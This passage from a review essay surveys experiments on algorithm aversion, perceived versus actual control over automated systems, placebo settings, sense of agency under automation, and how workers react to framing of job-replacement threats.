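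However, Bohlen and colleagues did not retest the more surprising result, that even a tiny amount of control is enough. Their participants had a meaningful amount of control, much like people with the 10-percentile limit, because fifty bikes is more than half of the model's average error. No group was given a nearly useless adjustment. The strongest support for the surprising result therefore still comes from the original researchers, who also replicated it with a limit on the number of forecasts people could change.

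The study also tested whether people would accept a model if they could see how it worked. Half of the participants saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature or time of day, changed the model's prediction. Of these, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who saw no graphs. People who saw the graphs also made slightly smaller errors, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers estimated that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect such a small effect reliably.

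The researchers studied one form of transparency. Participants saw the graphs once, before they knew they would have to choose, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone studied them. The graphs described the model in general and didn't explain individual predictions. A claims handler who can see which weather record an AI agent used has more practical help. Still, letting people adjust the output increased uptake more than a general explanation did.

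People who could change the model's predictions freely had an average error of 100 bikes. The average error was 128 for people who could only accept or reject the model, many of whom rejected it, and about 80 for the model itself. Sixty-eight participants beat the model, and all but one of them had seen its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that some people can find and fix a model's shortcomings. Some may also have been lucky, since a small change to an uncertain forecast will often bring it closer to the truth by chance.

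### Choosing how the model is built

Adjusting a forecast is outcome control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023) compared it with process control, in which people chose what went into the model or which algorithm the researchers would train. The study ran on Mechanical Turk and Prolific.

Choosing the training algorithm reduced algorithm aversion, but changing the inputs did not. Giving people both outcome and process control reduced aversion no more than giving them one or the other, which fits the idea that people want some say but gain little from more of it. The result for inputs is odd, because deciding whether a model should consider a student's earlier grades is easier to understand than choosing between two training methods. A claims handler would probably also have stronger views about which facts matter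 than about the mathematics. Choosing an algorithm may have felt more like choosing the forecaster.

Cheng and Chouldechova only partly reproduced the previously reported benefit of outcome control. An earlier workshop version of their paper, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), discusses the difficulty of replicating studies that recruit participants online. Together with the successful bike-rental study, this work suggests that the effect is real but its size depends on who takes part and how researchers run the study.

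### An AI that removes the options

The forecasting studies start with a fixed model and give people more control over it, whereas *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI system that took options away. Its 274 participants, also from Prolific, watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone. Near the end of each video something went wrong, such as strong wind or a failing battery, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick an action. The screen always showed six actions. Depending on the condition, the AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. It never greyed out the correct action.

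Participants rated their autonomy on a seven-point scale, using statements such as "I can make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently". This is close to a measure of perceived control, which the forecasting studies lacked. People with one available action felt less autonomous than people with two, four or six, and found the task less meaningful than people with two or six. Both gaps widened over the course of the experiment. The number of actions did not detectably affect how much fun people had.

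As in the study of test scores, a little control seemed to have a large effect. Two options restored most of the feeling of autonomy, and adding more brought no clear gain. Faas and colleagues suggest that an AI could therefore rule out bad actions without harming motivation, as long as it leaves the person some choice.

People with a single option made the fastest and most accurate decisions. This follows from the design, because the one action they could select was always right. The AI made no mistakes in the nine scenarios that counted, and the tenth ended in a crash whatever anyone did. If the AI had greyed out the right action, people with one option could not have saved the drone. The result therefore shows that removing choices helps when the AI is reliable, but not what happens when the AI is wrong.

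Among people with at least two options, each extra point on the scale of perceived autonomy went with about 5 percentage points more correct decisions, after adjusting for the number of options and the round. People who feel in control might try harder, as the responsibility prediction holds. But participants learned after each decision whether they had saved the drone, and people who keep succeeding may well come to feel more in control. More motivated participants also took longer to decide but were no more accurate, which counts against a simple explanation based on effort.

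### When other things matter more than control

In the forecasting experiments, people chose between an algorithm and their own judgement. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) instead asked people to choose between an algorithm and a human expert, and varied whether each left them the final say. This separates the wish for control from any dislike of machines.

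In an imagined investment decision, 211 British participants preferred whichever adviser promised the higher return (21% rather than 3%). The promised return explained 20% to 26% of the variation in their preferences, depending on whether the human or the algorithm offered it. Control over the final decision explained only 1% to 2%. When the researchers gave another 210 people £1 to invest for real, control had no significant effect. In an imagined dating service, control explained 13% to 15% of the variation and the accuracy of the match explained 8% to 10%.

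The experiments aren't quite a fair test of whether people care more about control in love than in money, because the higher return was seven times the lower one, while the accuracy of the match rose only from 75% to 95%. Control might have mattered more with a smaller gap in returns. The experiments do show that people will give up the final say for a large enough benefit. For an employee, that suggests a bigger issue such as pay or job security could easily outweigh the power to edit a system's output.

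### Volunteers and employees

None of the participants in these studies stood to lose a job. A more accurate model brings a bigger bonus to someone forecasting test scores, but a claims handler may want a system less the better it does her work. Her corrections could also help developers improve the system, so being allowed to adjust it might feel like being asked to train her replacement.

Choosing a model is also different from accepting one that an employer imposes. Volunteers who disliked a fixed model could use their own forecasts instead, but the handler may have no such alternative. The imposed first round of the third test-score experiment comes closest to her position, but it lasted only ten forecasts and everyone could choose freely afterwards. Dietvorst and colleagues advise managers that staff who have to use an imperfect algorithm unchanged may become dissatisfied or push for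 a change. That is plausible, but they measured the satisfaction of online workers earning a dollar or two, not of employees who had lost discretion over their own work.

Expertise may also affect how people respond to algorithms. Most participants had no special skill at predicting maths scores or bike rentals, so they lost little by giving up their own judgement. Faas and colleagues suspect that losing autonomy would affect expert drone pilots more than people already used to supervising. Professionals often resist algorithms. In a survey of 149 professional forecasters that Dietvorst and colleagues cite, many didn't use algorithms or gave them too little weight. But the survey didn't test whether being able to make small adjustments would change this, and Dietvorst and colleagues say that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative.

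The effects of control could weaken or grow over time. The bike-rental study took about 20 minutes, and people interacted with the drone system for about 10. Someone who spends months making adjustments that barely affect the result may notice this and could come to value that small amount of control less. But the feeling of lost autonomy grew over just ten drone videos, so removing choices could do more harm in a job than in an experiment.

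Participants in these experiments had real control, even when it was tiny. A person who moved a forecast by 2 percentiles changed the number that decided her bonus. But if people respond to having any say at all, a designer might get the same response without giving them real control. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could offer "pseudo-choices" that make people feel autonomous but have little practical effect.

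## Experiments in which people feel more control than they have

A pseudo-choice gives people perceived control without actual control. Psychologists have studied this since 1975, when Ellen Langer described the *illusion of control*, in which people expect to win a game of chance more often than the odds justify. Langer's participants had no influence over the result, unlike people who moved a forecast by 2 percentiles.

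### Choosing a lottery ticket

In Langer's best-known experiment, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets with pictures of football players. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) reports that 27 people chose their own ticket and 26 received one from the experimenter. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. People who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 for it on average, and the others wanted $1.96.

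In another of the experiments, some people learned the three numbers on their lottery ticket over several days and others learned them all at once. The experimenter then offered to swap the ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers over several days, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. Feeling involved apparently made people more likely to turn down a better chance of winning.

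The ticket prices are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, a person might ask more for a ticket because she likes the player on it or would hate to sell a winner. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants to test whether choosing makes people feel luckier. In the first, 794 people on Mechanical Turk either chose three numbers from 1 to 6 or received three at random, and won 20 cents if the computer drew one of them. On a nine-point scale, those who chose rated their chances at 5.49 and those who didn't at 5.45. In the third experiment, people could bet up to 50 cents on a number, and those who chose and those who didn't both bet 21 cents on average. Overall, choosing made people feel more likely to win mainly when it improved their odds.

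In the one exception, a prize lay in one of several boxes, and a minority of people rated the box they had chosen as more likely to contain it. But Klusowski and colleagues also asked for ratings before the choice, and these showed that people had already favoured that box, so their choice reflected an existing illusion. Langer's results had also failed to replicate in four experiments from 1995, quoted in the blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015).

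Clark and Wohl accept that the act of choosing changes little, but they doubt that this refutes Langer. Real lottery players often pick family birthdays because they already think those numbers are special, and an experiment with meaningless numbers leaves such beliefs out. If they are right, a button that does nothing would probably have more effect on a claims handler who already trusts her own judgement than on one who doesn't.

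Clark and Wohl also describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause severe anxiety. Patients who believed they could lower the carbon dioxide with a dial had fewer panic symptoms and felt less anxious, although the dial did nothing. False control can therefore reduce fear, but these patients thought the dial controlled what frightened them, whereas a handler who fears redundancy can only override payouts.

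### Settings that do nothing

Social media companies offer many settings whose effects users can't easily check, such as "see fewer posts like this". *The illusion of control* (2018), by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, tested such settings in an interview study and an online study with an experimental news feed. Viewers were more satisfied with the feed when it had a control setting, whether or not the setting worked. The researchers called these settings placebos.

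When the feed did not match what users had asked for, they often took responsibility for the mismatch, even if the setting worked at random. This matters for oversight because a claims handler with a "strictness" slider that does nothing might see an odd payout, assume she set the slider badly, and not report a fault. The feed studies can't show whether this would happen, because a feed has no correct answer for users to compare it with.

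Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, tested four explanations for why placebo settings please people. In the spring of 2023 they showed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds to 762 people from a random sample of American households. Two of the five groups had no setting, and one of these saw a shuffled feed. The other three had a slider that selected posts by popularity, an identical-looking slider that only shuffled them, or a button that swapped the first two threads.

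| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People expect the setting to improve the feed | Those who use a slider feel more in control and therefore more satisfied, even if it is fake | Supported, but the effect was small |
| People have learned to enjoy clicking | Those who press any button are more satisfied, without feeling more in control | Little support |
| People value having the option | Those who have a slider are more satisfied even if they never touch it | Little support |
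| Shuffling makes the feed more interesting | People prefer a shuffled feed even without a setting | Little support |

In 2018, Vaccaro and colleagues found that a placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. Hsu and colleagues estimated a much smaller gain of 0.13 points from offering a setting, with a 96% probability that the gain was below 0.45. One reason for the smaller gain is that only 28% of people with the placebo slider used it. Using it raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%.

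Another possible reason is that the original feed showed only ten posts at a time. Moving the slider, even a random one, brought up new posts, whereas Hsu's participants could keep scrolling. If this is the explanation, the original placebo gave people some actual control, and part of their satisfaction was justified.

The evidence for the expectations explanation is indirect. Hsu and colleagues avoided asking people what they expected, because asking can change expectations. People also chose whether to use the slider, so those who used it may have differed from those who didn't in ways the statistical adjustments missed.

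The researchers repeated parts of the study with Twitter users and analysed 123 people who browsed their own feeds. The effect on satisfaction was again small. People who had a slider but never touched it rated their control higher than people without one, but were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suggest that "I felt in control" can mean either that a person could have changed the feed or that she did. Surveys about AI at work could have the same problem. A handler who agrees that she is "in control" of the agents may mean she is allowed to override them, or that she often does.

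In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues told some participants that an AI would help them by adapting the difficulty of word puzzles, for example by analysing their webcam image. No such AI existed. People who believed in it expected to do better, and in the second of the two experiments, which had 100 participants, they also thought afterwards that they had. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of people who expected no help. The experiments show that an interface can raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. They didn't test whether people would catch an AI's mistakes, because the errors were the participants' own.

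### Measuring the sense of agency

Ratings of the sense of agency are easy to collect, but people may give the answer they think is expected or infer afterwards what they must have felt.

The other common measure is *intentional binding*, the perceived shortening of the interval between a voluntary action and its effect. In an invented example, a woman presses a key, hears a tone one second later, and estimates the gap at 0.8 seconds. When a computer triggers the tone one second after a light comes on, she estimates the gap at a full second. The 0.2-second difference is the binding effect, and researchers take a larger effect as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. People don't know what their estimates are used to measure, so they have little reason to adjust them. However, other factors, such as attention, may also change how long a gap seems.

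### When an autopilot takes over

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures in a simple flight simulator. Their 13 participants came from a French aerospace laboratory but had no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. Each watched a plane follow its route and had to change its heading when another aircraft got in the way. The researchers compared four arrangements:

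1. The participant chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it.
2. The system chose the heading, and the participant set and engaged it.
3. The system chose and set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
4. The system did everything while the participant watched.

A message then reported whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated how long the message had taken to appear. The real delay was 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds. After nine trials with each arrangement, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

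With each step towards automation, participants gave lower ratings and estimated longer delays, so their sense of agency fell on both measures. They pressed the same button in the first three arrangements, so the drop between those must have come from losing the earlier steps. Jobs that reduce people to approving could have the same effect. A claims handler who reads a finished summary and presses "pay" is in much the same position as participants in the third arrangement, and the results suggest she would feel less that the decision was hers than if she had worked it out herself.

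The participants' feelings of control followed their actual control, so they were not under an illusion. The experiment was small, though, and the binding measure did not differ between the arrangements at the shortest delay. The headings the system suggested would have avoided the other aircraft, so participants had no bad advice to catch. Berberian and colleagues left it to later research to determine whether people who feel more agency also perform better.

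### When the computer improves a person's performance

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, found a very different pattern. In each of two experiments, 30 adults aged 18 to 31 used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar, in trials lasting under 17 seconds. Without telling them, the researchers had the computer reduce the distance between the cursor and its target by a fixed percentage. At 90% automation, for example, a participant whose joystick was 100 pixels off would see the cursor 10 pixels off. At 100%, the joystick had no effect.

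After each trial, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far the cursor had been under their control.

| Automation | Control rating compared with full manual control |
|---|---|
| 33% | Higher |
| 66% | Not significantly different |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | Not significantly different |
| 95% | Lower |
| 100% | Lower |

Ueda and colleagues conclude that the sense of agency rises with automation and begins to decline beyond 90%, so a small contribution may be enough to preserve it. The evidence for the effect of a small contribution is stronger than the evidence for the rise and decline. People who supplied a tenth of the usual influence felt roughly as much in control as people who did everything, though thirty people may be too few to reveal a modest drop at 80% or 90%. Ratings were clearly above those for manual control only at 33%, and they peaked before 90%, the point beyond which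 they fell below those for manual control.

Joystick users kept their sense of agency, unlike participants in the flight simulator, because they kept moving throughout and saw themselves doing well. The autopilot took over whole steps, and participants could see which ones they had lost. Ueda and colleagues argue that people compare the result they expect from their own movements with the result they see. A small gap is easy to miss, so people take credit for the computer's help. When the gap grows, they stop believing the success is theirs.

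Participants didn't know about the automation, whereas office workers usually do. But Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment in which computer assistance increased people's sense of agency even after researchers told them about it. A closer office equivalent to the hidden automation might be software that corrects a handler's figures as she types, without alerting her. She would probably feel skilled and in charge, but might not notice how much she had come to depend on it.

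Two details are relevant to errors, although the researchers didn't test whether anyone could detect a fault. In the recordings they published, participants' own joystick movements strayed further from the target as automation increased, because their mistakes no longer mattered much. And when the computer made tracking worse instead of better, people rated their own performance lower, although the sample recordings suggest they were steering about as well as before. They had no reason to suspect the computer, so they blamed themselves for a system's fault, as the users of the random feed slider did.

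### Agency and acceptance can move apart

If feeling in control makes people accept a system, they should most readily accept the systems that give them the strongest sense of agency. Some experiments support this. In a 2022 study by Quentin Vantrepotte and colleagues, an assistance system imposed choices on people. When it showed how confident it was, people partly regained their sense of agency and found the system more acceptable. Kevin Le Goff and colleagues had earlier found similar benefits when a system announced what it was about to do. In *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) propose designing such explanations by studying how people coordinate with each other.

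In the group's next experiment, *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) recruited 40 people and analysed data from 34, excluding six whose time estimates bore little relation to the real intervals. Participants saw a cloud of moving dots and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. In some trials they chose the direction, and in others they had to follow the system's choice. The system was less accurate than the participants, about as accurate, or more accurate.

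| | Low reliability | Medium reliability | High reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding: how far people underestimated the delay, in milliseconds | 159 | 146 | 127 |
| Agreement with choices the system imposed (1 to 8) | 4.94 | 5.65 | 6.28 |
| Usefulness rating | 45 | 55 | 67 |

People found the most reliable system the most useful, but their sense of agency, as measured by binding, was weakest with it. Reliability affected binding only when the system displayed its confidence. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into a task when they can't rely on the system, and that binding reflects this effort.

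One result makes it doubtful that binding measures control at all. When the system didn't display its confidence, binding was stronger in trials where people had to follow the system than in trials where they chose for themselves. If binding measured only the feeling of control, this would mean that people felt more in control when they had no choice. The researchers did not ask people to rate their control, in case this influenced how acceptable they said the system was, so there is no second measure to check binding against.

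This experiment came closest to measuring whether people catch errors. Participants rated their agreement with each imposed choice before learning whether it was right, and they agreed less with the unreliable system, so they noticed that it was worse. But the researchers did not report agreement separately for right and wrong choices, and participants who suspected a mistake had to accept it anyway. When people chose freely, seeing the best system's confidence made them more accurate, while seeing the weaker systems' confidence made no significant difference, which is weak evidence that poor advice didn't mislead them. The reports do not show whether people who felt more agency were better at spotting bad advice.

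### Balloons and risk

Feeling in control could also change how much risk people take. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, tested this with a balloon game. Each pump earns the player a little money, but the balloon bursts unpredictably, and the player then loses the money earned on it. Researchers use the number of pumps to measure risk-taking. In the first of three experiments, 55 students averaged 17.0 pumps per balloon when they pumped by hand and 14.8 when the computer pumped until they stopped it. These averages, like those below, leave out balloons that burst.

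In the second experiment, with 43 students, the computer always did the pumping, and the researchers varied only how it started. The conditions ranged from participants pressing any key whenever they liked to the balloon starting by itself. Ratings of control fell from 5.1 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale as the computer took over more of the start. In every condition, participants decided when to stop, and only that decision affected the payout. Freedom over an unimportant step therefore made people feel more in control of the whole task.

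The effect on risk was slight. People pumped 20.5 times when the balloon started by itself and 21.7 times when they chose when to press a key that the computer had specified. Pumping after a completely free start did not differ significantly from pumping in the other conditions. Chen and Zhang's analysis indicated that the sense of agency fully explained the link between automation and risk. But participants rated their control after each balloon, so some may have felt more in control because they had just done well.

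In the third experiment, 51 students played with a system that they knew would warn them in 80%, 50% or 20% of trials. With the most dependable system, they rated their control higher than with the least dependable (3.9 against 3.5) and pumped the balloon more (37.4 times against 32.5). Chen and Zhang call this greater risk-taking, but it may have been sensible. The warning came when the balloon was about half full, so players who saw it knew they could safely pump more, and the extra pumping didn't burst significantly more balloons.

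In this experiment, greater reliability went with a stronger sense of agency, whereas in the dot experiment it went with a weaker one. Chen and Zhang attribute the difference to the type of error, since their system missed dangers and they take the other to have raised false alarms. But the system in the dot experiment chose between left and right, so its errors were wrong answers, not false alarms in the usual sense. A simpler explanation is that the two teams measured agency differently, one with ratings and the other with binding.

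In the balloon game, Chen and Zhang compared how often balloons burst across levels of reliability, but not with and without a warning. The second comparison could have shown something about oversight, because a person who relies too much on a warning system will keep pumping when the warning fails to appear. Without it, the results don't show whether people who felt in control burst more balloons when a warning was missed.

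### Feeds, simulators and paid work

None of these experiments planted errors in a system's output and counted how many of them people corrected. Experiments that do this are a separate line of research, in which people have the final say over an AI's answers. Studies of feeds and the sense of agency are more useful for showing what produces a feeling of control, though some of their results are more likely than others to hold at work.

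The flight simulator experiment is probably the best guide, because its third arrangement resembles an approval job. Experienced staff might feel the loss of the earlier steps more than the novices did, as Faas and colleagues suspect of expert drone pilots. But experienced staff might also feel it less, if training and legal liability make them aware that the decision is theirs.

Experiments with social media feeds are a poorer guide to the workplace. Nobody is held responsible for a bad Twitter feed, and 60 seconds is too short to learn that a slider is fake, whereas employees have months and can talk to each other. The effect may also fade, since the settings on the social media that users in the 2018 study already used did little for their satisfaction. Many of them relied on tricks such as scrolling quickly.

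As in the forecasting experiments, no participant's job was at stake. In a real workplace, a fake control could do harm once staff realize it is fake. Hsu and colleagues warn that people who lose trust in settings may get less benefit even from those that work. Staff who discover that one override button does nothing would have good reason to stop using the others, including any that could prevent a wrong payout.

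## Experiments on the threat of replacement and how automation is described

An employer can also change how staff feel about a system by describing it differently, without changing its controls. For example, a manager can introduce the same AI agents as help with dull files or as a way to run the department with fewer people. Researchers have tested the effects of such descriptions and of more general warnings and reassurances about automation. They mostly recorded what people said soon after reading a short text, and they didn't ask anyone to check an AI system's work.

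### A figure for one's own occupation

Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed 4,284 American workers and jobseekers aged 24 to 54 in the spring of 2022. They asked each person how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to lose their job or fail to find one within ten years because of automation, robots or AI. The average answer was about 35%. Half of the participants then saw a risk figure for their occupation and how it compared with their own estimate. For someone who had answered 20%, a figure of 45% was 25 percentage points worse than they had expected. The other half saw no figure.

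People who received very bad news, meaning a figure at least 50 points above their own estimate, answered differently from people who saw no figure.

| What people stated | Effect of very bad news |
|---|---|
| Preferred average income tax rate | 4 percentage points higher |
| Preferred universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone | Roughly doubled |
| Likelihood of joining a union or staying in one | 9.3 percentage points higher |
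| Likelihood of retraining | No clear effect |
| Likelihood of switching occupation | No clear effect |

Good news changed less, although very good news reduced support for government spending on training and on income support for the poor.

Among people who saw no risk figure, those who feared automation more were much more likely to say they would retrain or change occupation. But raising the risk figure did not make people more likely to say so. Fearful workers may differ from others in ways that also make them want to leave, such as already disliking their jobs. The experiment provides no evidence that employers or governments can push workers into training by frightening them.

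The risk figures were averages of what workers in each occupation had guessed about their own jobs in a 2020 survey. Golin and Rauh told some participants that the figure came from people in similar jobs and others that it came from a study by expert economists at the University of Oxford. Oxford economists had analysed the survey, but Golin and Rauh call the word "experts" a "flattering addition". The stated source made no significant difference.

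At least one participant saw a figure 100 points above their own estimate. This is possible only if everyone surveyed in that occupation had answered 100%, so some of the averages probably came from a handful of people. Golin and Rauh say they used the figures only to shift people's beliefs and do not defend them as measures of risk. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how people react to a frightening number, whether or not the number is right.

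### Reassurance about the whole economy

*The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2023) tested a reassuring message in an early 2019 survey of 5,147 workers and jobseekers in the United States and Germany. More than half expected digital technologies to raise unemployment, and more than a quarter worried about becoming unemployed within five years.

One group read that the latest digital technologies do "not necessarily" reduce employment, because they can make firms more competitive. The text cited a study by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, which found that the spread of robots left total hours worked about the same. These readers worried less about rising unemployment, by 0.15 standard deviations, which is about the size of the gap in this worry between Americans who trust their government and those who don't.

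Their worry about their own jobs fell only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. This is reasonable, since a claims handler can believe that total employment will hold steady and still expect her insurer to shrink her team. Another group read that more qualified workers had displaced less qualified ones. This had little effect, probably because around 90% of respondents already expected automation to affect people unequally.

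Participants also entered a lottery for $1,000 or €1,000 and chose in advance how much of any winnings to give to charity. On average, the reassuring message did not change donations, support for welfare policies or stated willingness to train. However, people who were already optimistic about technology asked for less government help after reading it, while those with neutral views asked for slightly more. Charitable giving is real behaviour, but it has little to do with whether someone will accept automation at work.

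Four weeks later, Arntz and colleagues questioned 2,225 of the Americans again. Those who had read the reassuring message were still less worried than at first, but those who had read nothing were now less worried too, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. In the meantime, the comedian John Oliver had devoted an episode of his television show to automation, with a similar message. The effect of the reassuring message may have lasted while the show reassured those who had read nothing, or it may have faded and the show may have reassured both groups.

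Fear can also fade without outside reassurance. *Workplace automation*, a page from the French business school IÉSEG, describes research by Frank Goethals and Jennifer Ziegelmayer. The employees they interviewed generally thought that other roles were more at risk than theirs, or that they were safer than others in the same role. In an experiment, the threat of job automation lowered people's self-esteem and raised their anxiety. These effects soon disappeared because people convinced themselves that their jobs could not be automated.

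Goethals and Ziegelmayer warn that this false feeling of safety may make people less inclined to learn new skills. This is plausible, but in Golin and Rauh's experiment even very bad news did not increase people's intention to retrain, so a lack of fear may not be what stops them from retraining.

### An assistant or a replacement

These messages concerned automation in general, whereas Clauson's (2018) master's thesis, *Technological Job Disruptions*, tested how people react when a manager describes a particular tool as helping them or as able to replace them. She recruited workers through Mechanical Turk, paid them 60 cents and analysed the answers of 440 who passed her attention checks. The study was meant for people who worked at least 30 hours a week, though at least one participant reported working only 10. Participants imagined being a loan officer whose supervisor had emailed about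 EDGE-AI, a fictional system for processing loan applications.

| | Described as assisting | Described as replacing |
|---|---|---|
| What people who had tried it reported, according to the supervisor | It made their job easier, improved their decisions and freed them for other work | It could do their job, make all decisions by itself and do the job better than they could |
| Average job security, from 1 to 5 | 3.56 | 2.92 |
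| Average well-being at being asked to use it, from 1 to 5 | 3.54 | 3.05 |

Both differences are fairly large for this kind of research, at 0.72 and 0.57 standard deviations. But the job security result partly reflects that people had understood the email. They had just read that a tool could do their whole job, and were then asked how likely they were to lose it.

In the replacing version, the loan officer's job is threatened, but she also loses control over decisions and learns that the tool is better than she is. Any of these differences may have made people feel insecure. Separating them would require another version, such as one in which the tool makes every decision but the supervisor guarantees the officer's job.

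Participants could supposedly decide whether to use EDGE-AI, but those who read about replacement still felt less secure. Folkman's question, "Control over what?", applies here because participants could refuse the tool but couldn't stop the bank from giving it to someone else. However, every participant had a choice, so the experiment can't show whether having one made anyone feel safer.

Clauson also varied how the supervisor explained the investment. Some participants read that the bank wanted to cut costs and saw such tools as the future of "a more affordable workforce". Others read that the bank was a community that wanted to help its people develop, and the rest read no explanation. The explanations made no significant difference to job security or well-being, whether the tool assisted or replaced workers.

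Organisational support may still matter despite this result. In a check on whether the emails had worked, the thesis reports that participants rated the bank's support 2.05 on average after the cost-cutting email and 3.41 after the supportive one. But the test statistic is far too small for a gap of that size and would fit a gap of about 0.4 points. The emails may therefore have barely changed how supported people felt. Workers may also give little weight to an email in which a company calls itself a community.

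Clauson asked participants whether they would adopt the tool, but only to make the scenario more realistic, and she left the answers out of her analysis. Her results therefore concern how people felt about the tool rather than whether they would accept it, and someone might feel anxious about it and still agree to use it. Because nobody used the tool, the experiment also can't show whether people would check an "assistant" more carefully than a "replacement".

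### Stories of AI in control

The theory of job insecurity leaves open whether control over a system's output can make people feel in control of their jobs. A recent preprint, *Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace*, suggests that people do connect the two. In its first study, a randomised experiment with 314 people, stories that emphasised AI's control over humans made participants more anxious about AI replacing them in their jobs. The size of the effect depended on how useful people thought AI was, but not on how easy they thought it was to use. In a second, observational study of 1,189 people, those who saw AI as having control over humans were also more anxious about replacement, though the anxiety could equally have shaped how they saw AI.

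If stories about who is in control affect how safe people feel in their jobs, a company might calm its staff by emphasising that "humans make the final decision", even if it plans to employ fewer people. The experiment only partly supports this, because it showed that stories of AI control raise fear, which doesn't mean that stories of human control lower it.

*As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (Dolan, 2026) describes related experiments that Liying Xu, Feng Yu and colleagues published in *Perceived Robot Threat Enhances Preference for Hierarchy*. In the first, 270 people in China read an article headed either "Robots: Replacing Human Labor?" or "Robots: Just a Fad?". Those who read about replacement felt less control over their lives, and people who felt less control more strongly preferred clear social rankings. The researchers' explanation is that people who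 feel they are losing control look for order elsewhere.

In the second experiment, 400 people read one of the two articles. Half of them then wrote about a time when they had felt highly in control, and the other half wrote about an everyday routine. The threatening article strengthened the preference for hierarchy among people who wrote about a routine, but not among those who recalled being in control.

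Recalling control gave people no power over robots or employers. Like the fake dial that calmed patients with panic disorder, it changed how they felt without changing their situation. But the researchers measured preference for hierarchy, not acceptance of robots. Someone who wants clear rankings might obey a manager who introduces a robot and still try to avoid using it.

The experiments also compared a threatening article with a dismissive one and included no neutral article, so the difference could have arisen because one article frightened people or because the other reassured them. In the third experiment, with 458 people, the threat came from videos of capable robots. It had no significant effect on people who had read an essay, made up by the researchers, that described a society with strong laws for handling AI. Yu cautions that the results may differ elsewhere because all the participants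 were from China, where people tend to accept unequal hierarchies more readily.

### Losing a job to a machine or to a person

Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) found in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* that people generally prefer other workers to be replaced by humans rather than robots, but would rather lose their own job to a robot than to a person. The research comprised 11 scenario studies and surveys with over 2,000 people in Europe and North America, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019).

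Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) describes studies in which people read about a firm that needed to cut costs and could replace its employees with new employees or with robots. Some participants judged the firm as outsiders, and others imagined losing their own job to the replacement. Workplace Insight (2019) reports that 67% of the outsiders preferred human replacements, compared with 40% of those who imagined losing their own job.

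Granulo and colleagues explain the reversal by two kinds of threat. Being replaced by a human threatens people's self-worth more, because they compare themselves more with other people than with machines, while being replaced by a robot threatens their economic future more, because it may make their skills obsolete. When people imagine losing their own job, the threat to their self-worth matters more. The researchers also found the pattern among people who had recently become unemployed, so it does not seem limited to people with secure jobs who imagine losing them.

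The people in the scenario could not keep their jobs, so preferring to be replaced by a robot does not mean they accept automation. A claims handler who would rather lose her job to an AI agent than to a cheaper colleague may still try to prevent both. The result is more useful for predicting how people will feel after a dismissal than whether they will accept automation. Christoph Fuchs, one of the researchers, suggests that people who lose their jobs to robots need new skills more than help with their self-esteem.

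Fuchs also thinks it conceivable that employee representatives will resist job losses less strongly when the cause is automation than when it is something like outsourcing. If so, an employer has a reason to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. This is compatible with Golin and Rauh's finding that very bad news about automation made workers keener on unions, because a threat from automation could make workers organise more than no threat would, but less than a threat from outsourcing. Neither team observed actual resistance.

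### Whether reassurance is honest

An employer who learns that the word "assistant" makes staff feel safer has a reason to use it even if it plans to replace them. Workers who believe the label might help to improve the system by correcting its mistakes, put off looking for other work or see no need to organise. If the label is misleading, their acceptance would rest on a false belief and would not be informed consent. Golin and Rauh's results suggest that false reassurance could also harm workers collectively. If bad news makes people more supportive of unions, workers who never hear it lose a reason to join one while they can still influence the terms of any cuts.

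Workers can also be too afraid. Carrier Management (2022) describes research in the United States, Singapore, India and Taiwan in which workers felt insecure because of robots even in industries that did not use them. The lead researcher, Kai Chi Yam, said that robots did not seem to be taking many jobs yet, at least in the United States, and called many of the fears "rather subjective". Someone who leaves a good job or refuses a helpful tool because of an exaggerated fear is also acting on a false belief. Correcting that belief with accurate information respects the worker's judgement and doesn't exploit it.

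The message Arntz and colleagues used comes close to this. They worded it cautiously, named the study behind it and chose a claim that agreed with most of the research at the time. Of the people who read one of their two messages, 87% considered it trustworthy. The message still stretched the evidence a little by applying a finding about robots to digital technologies in general. The researchers acknowledge this and defend it as a use of one example.

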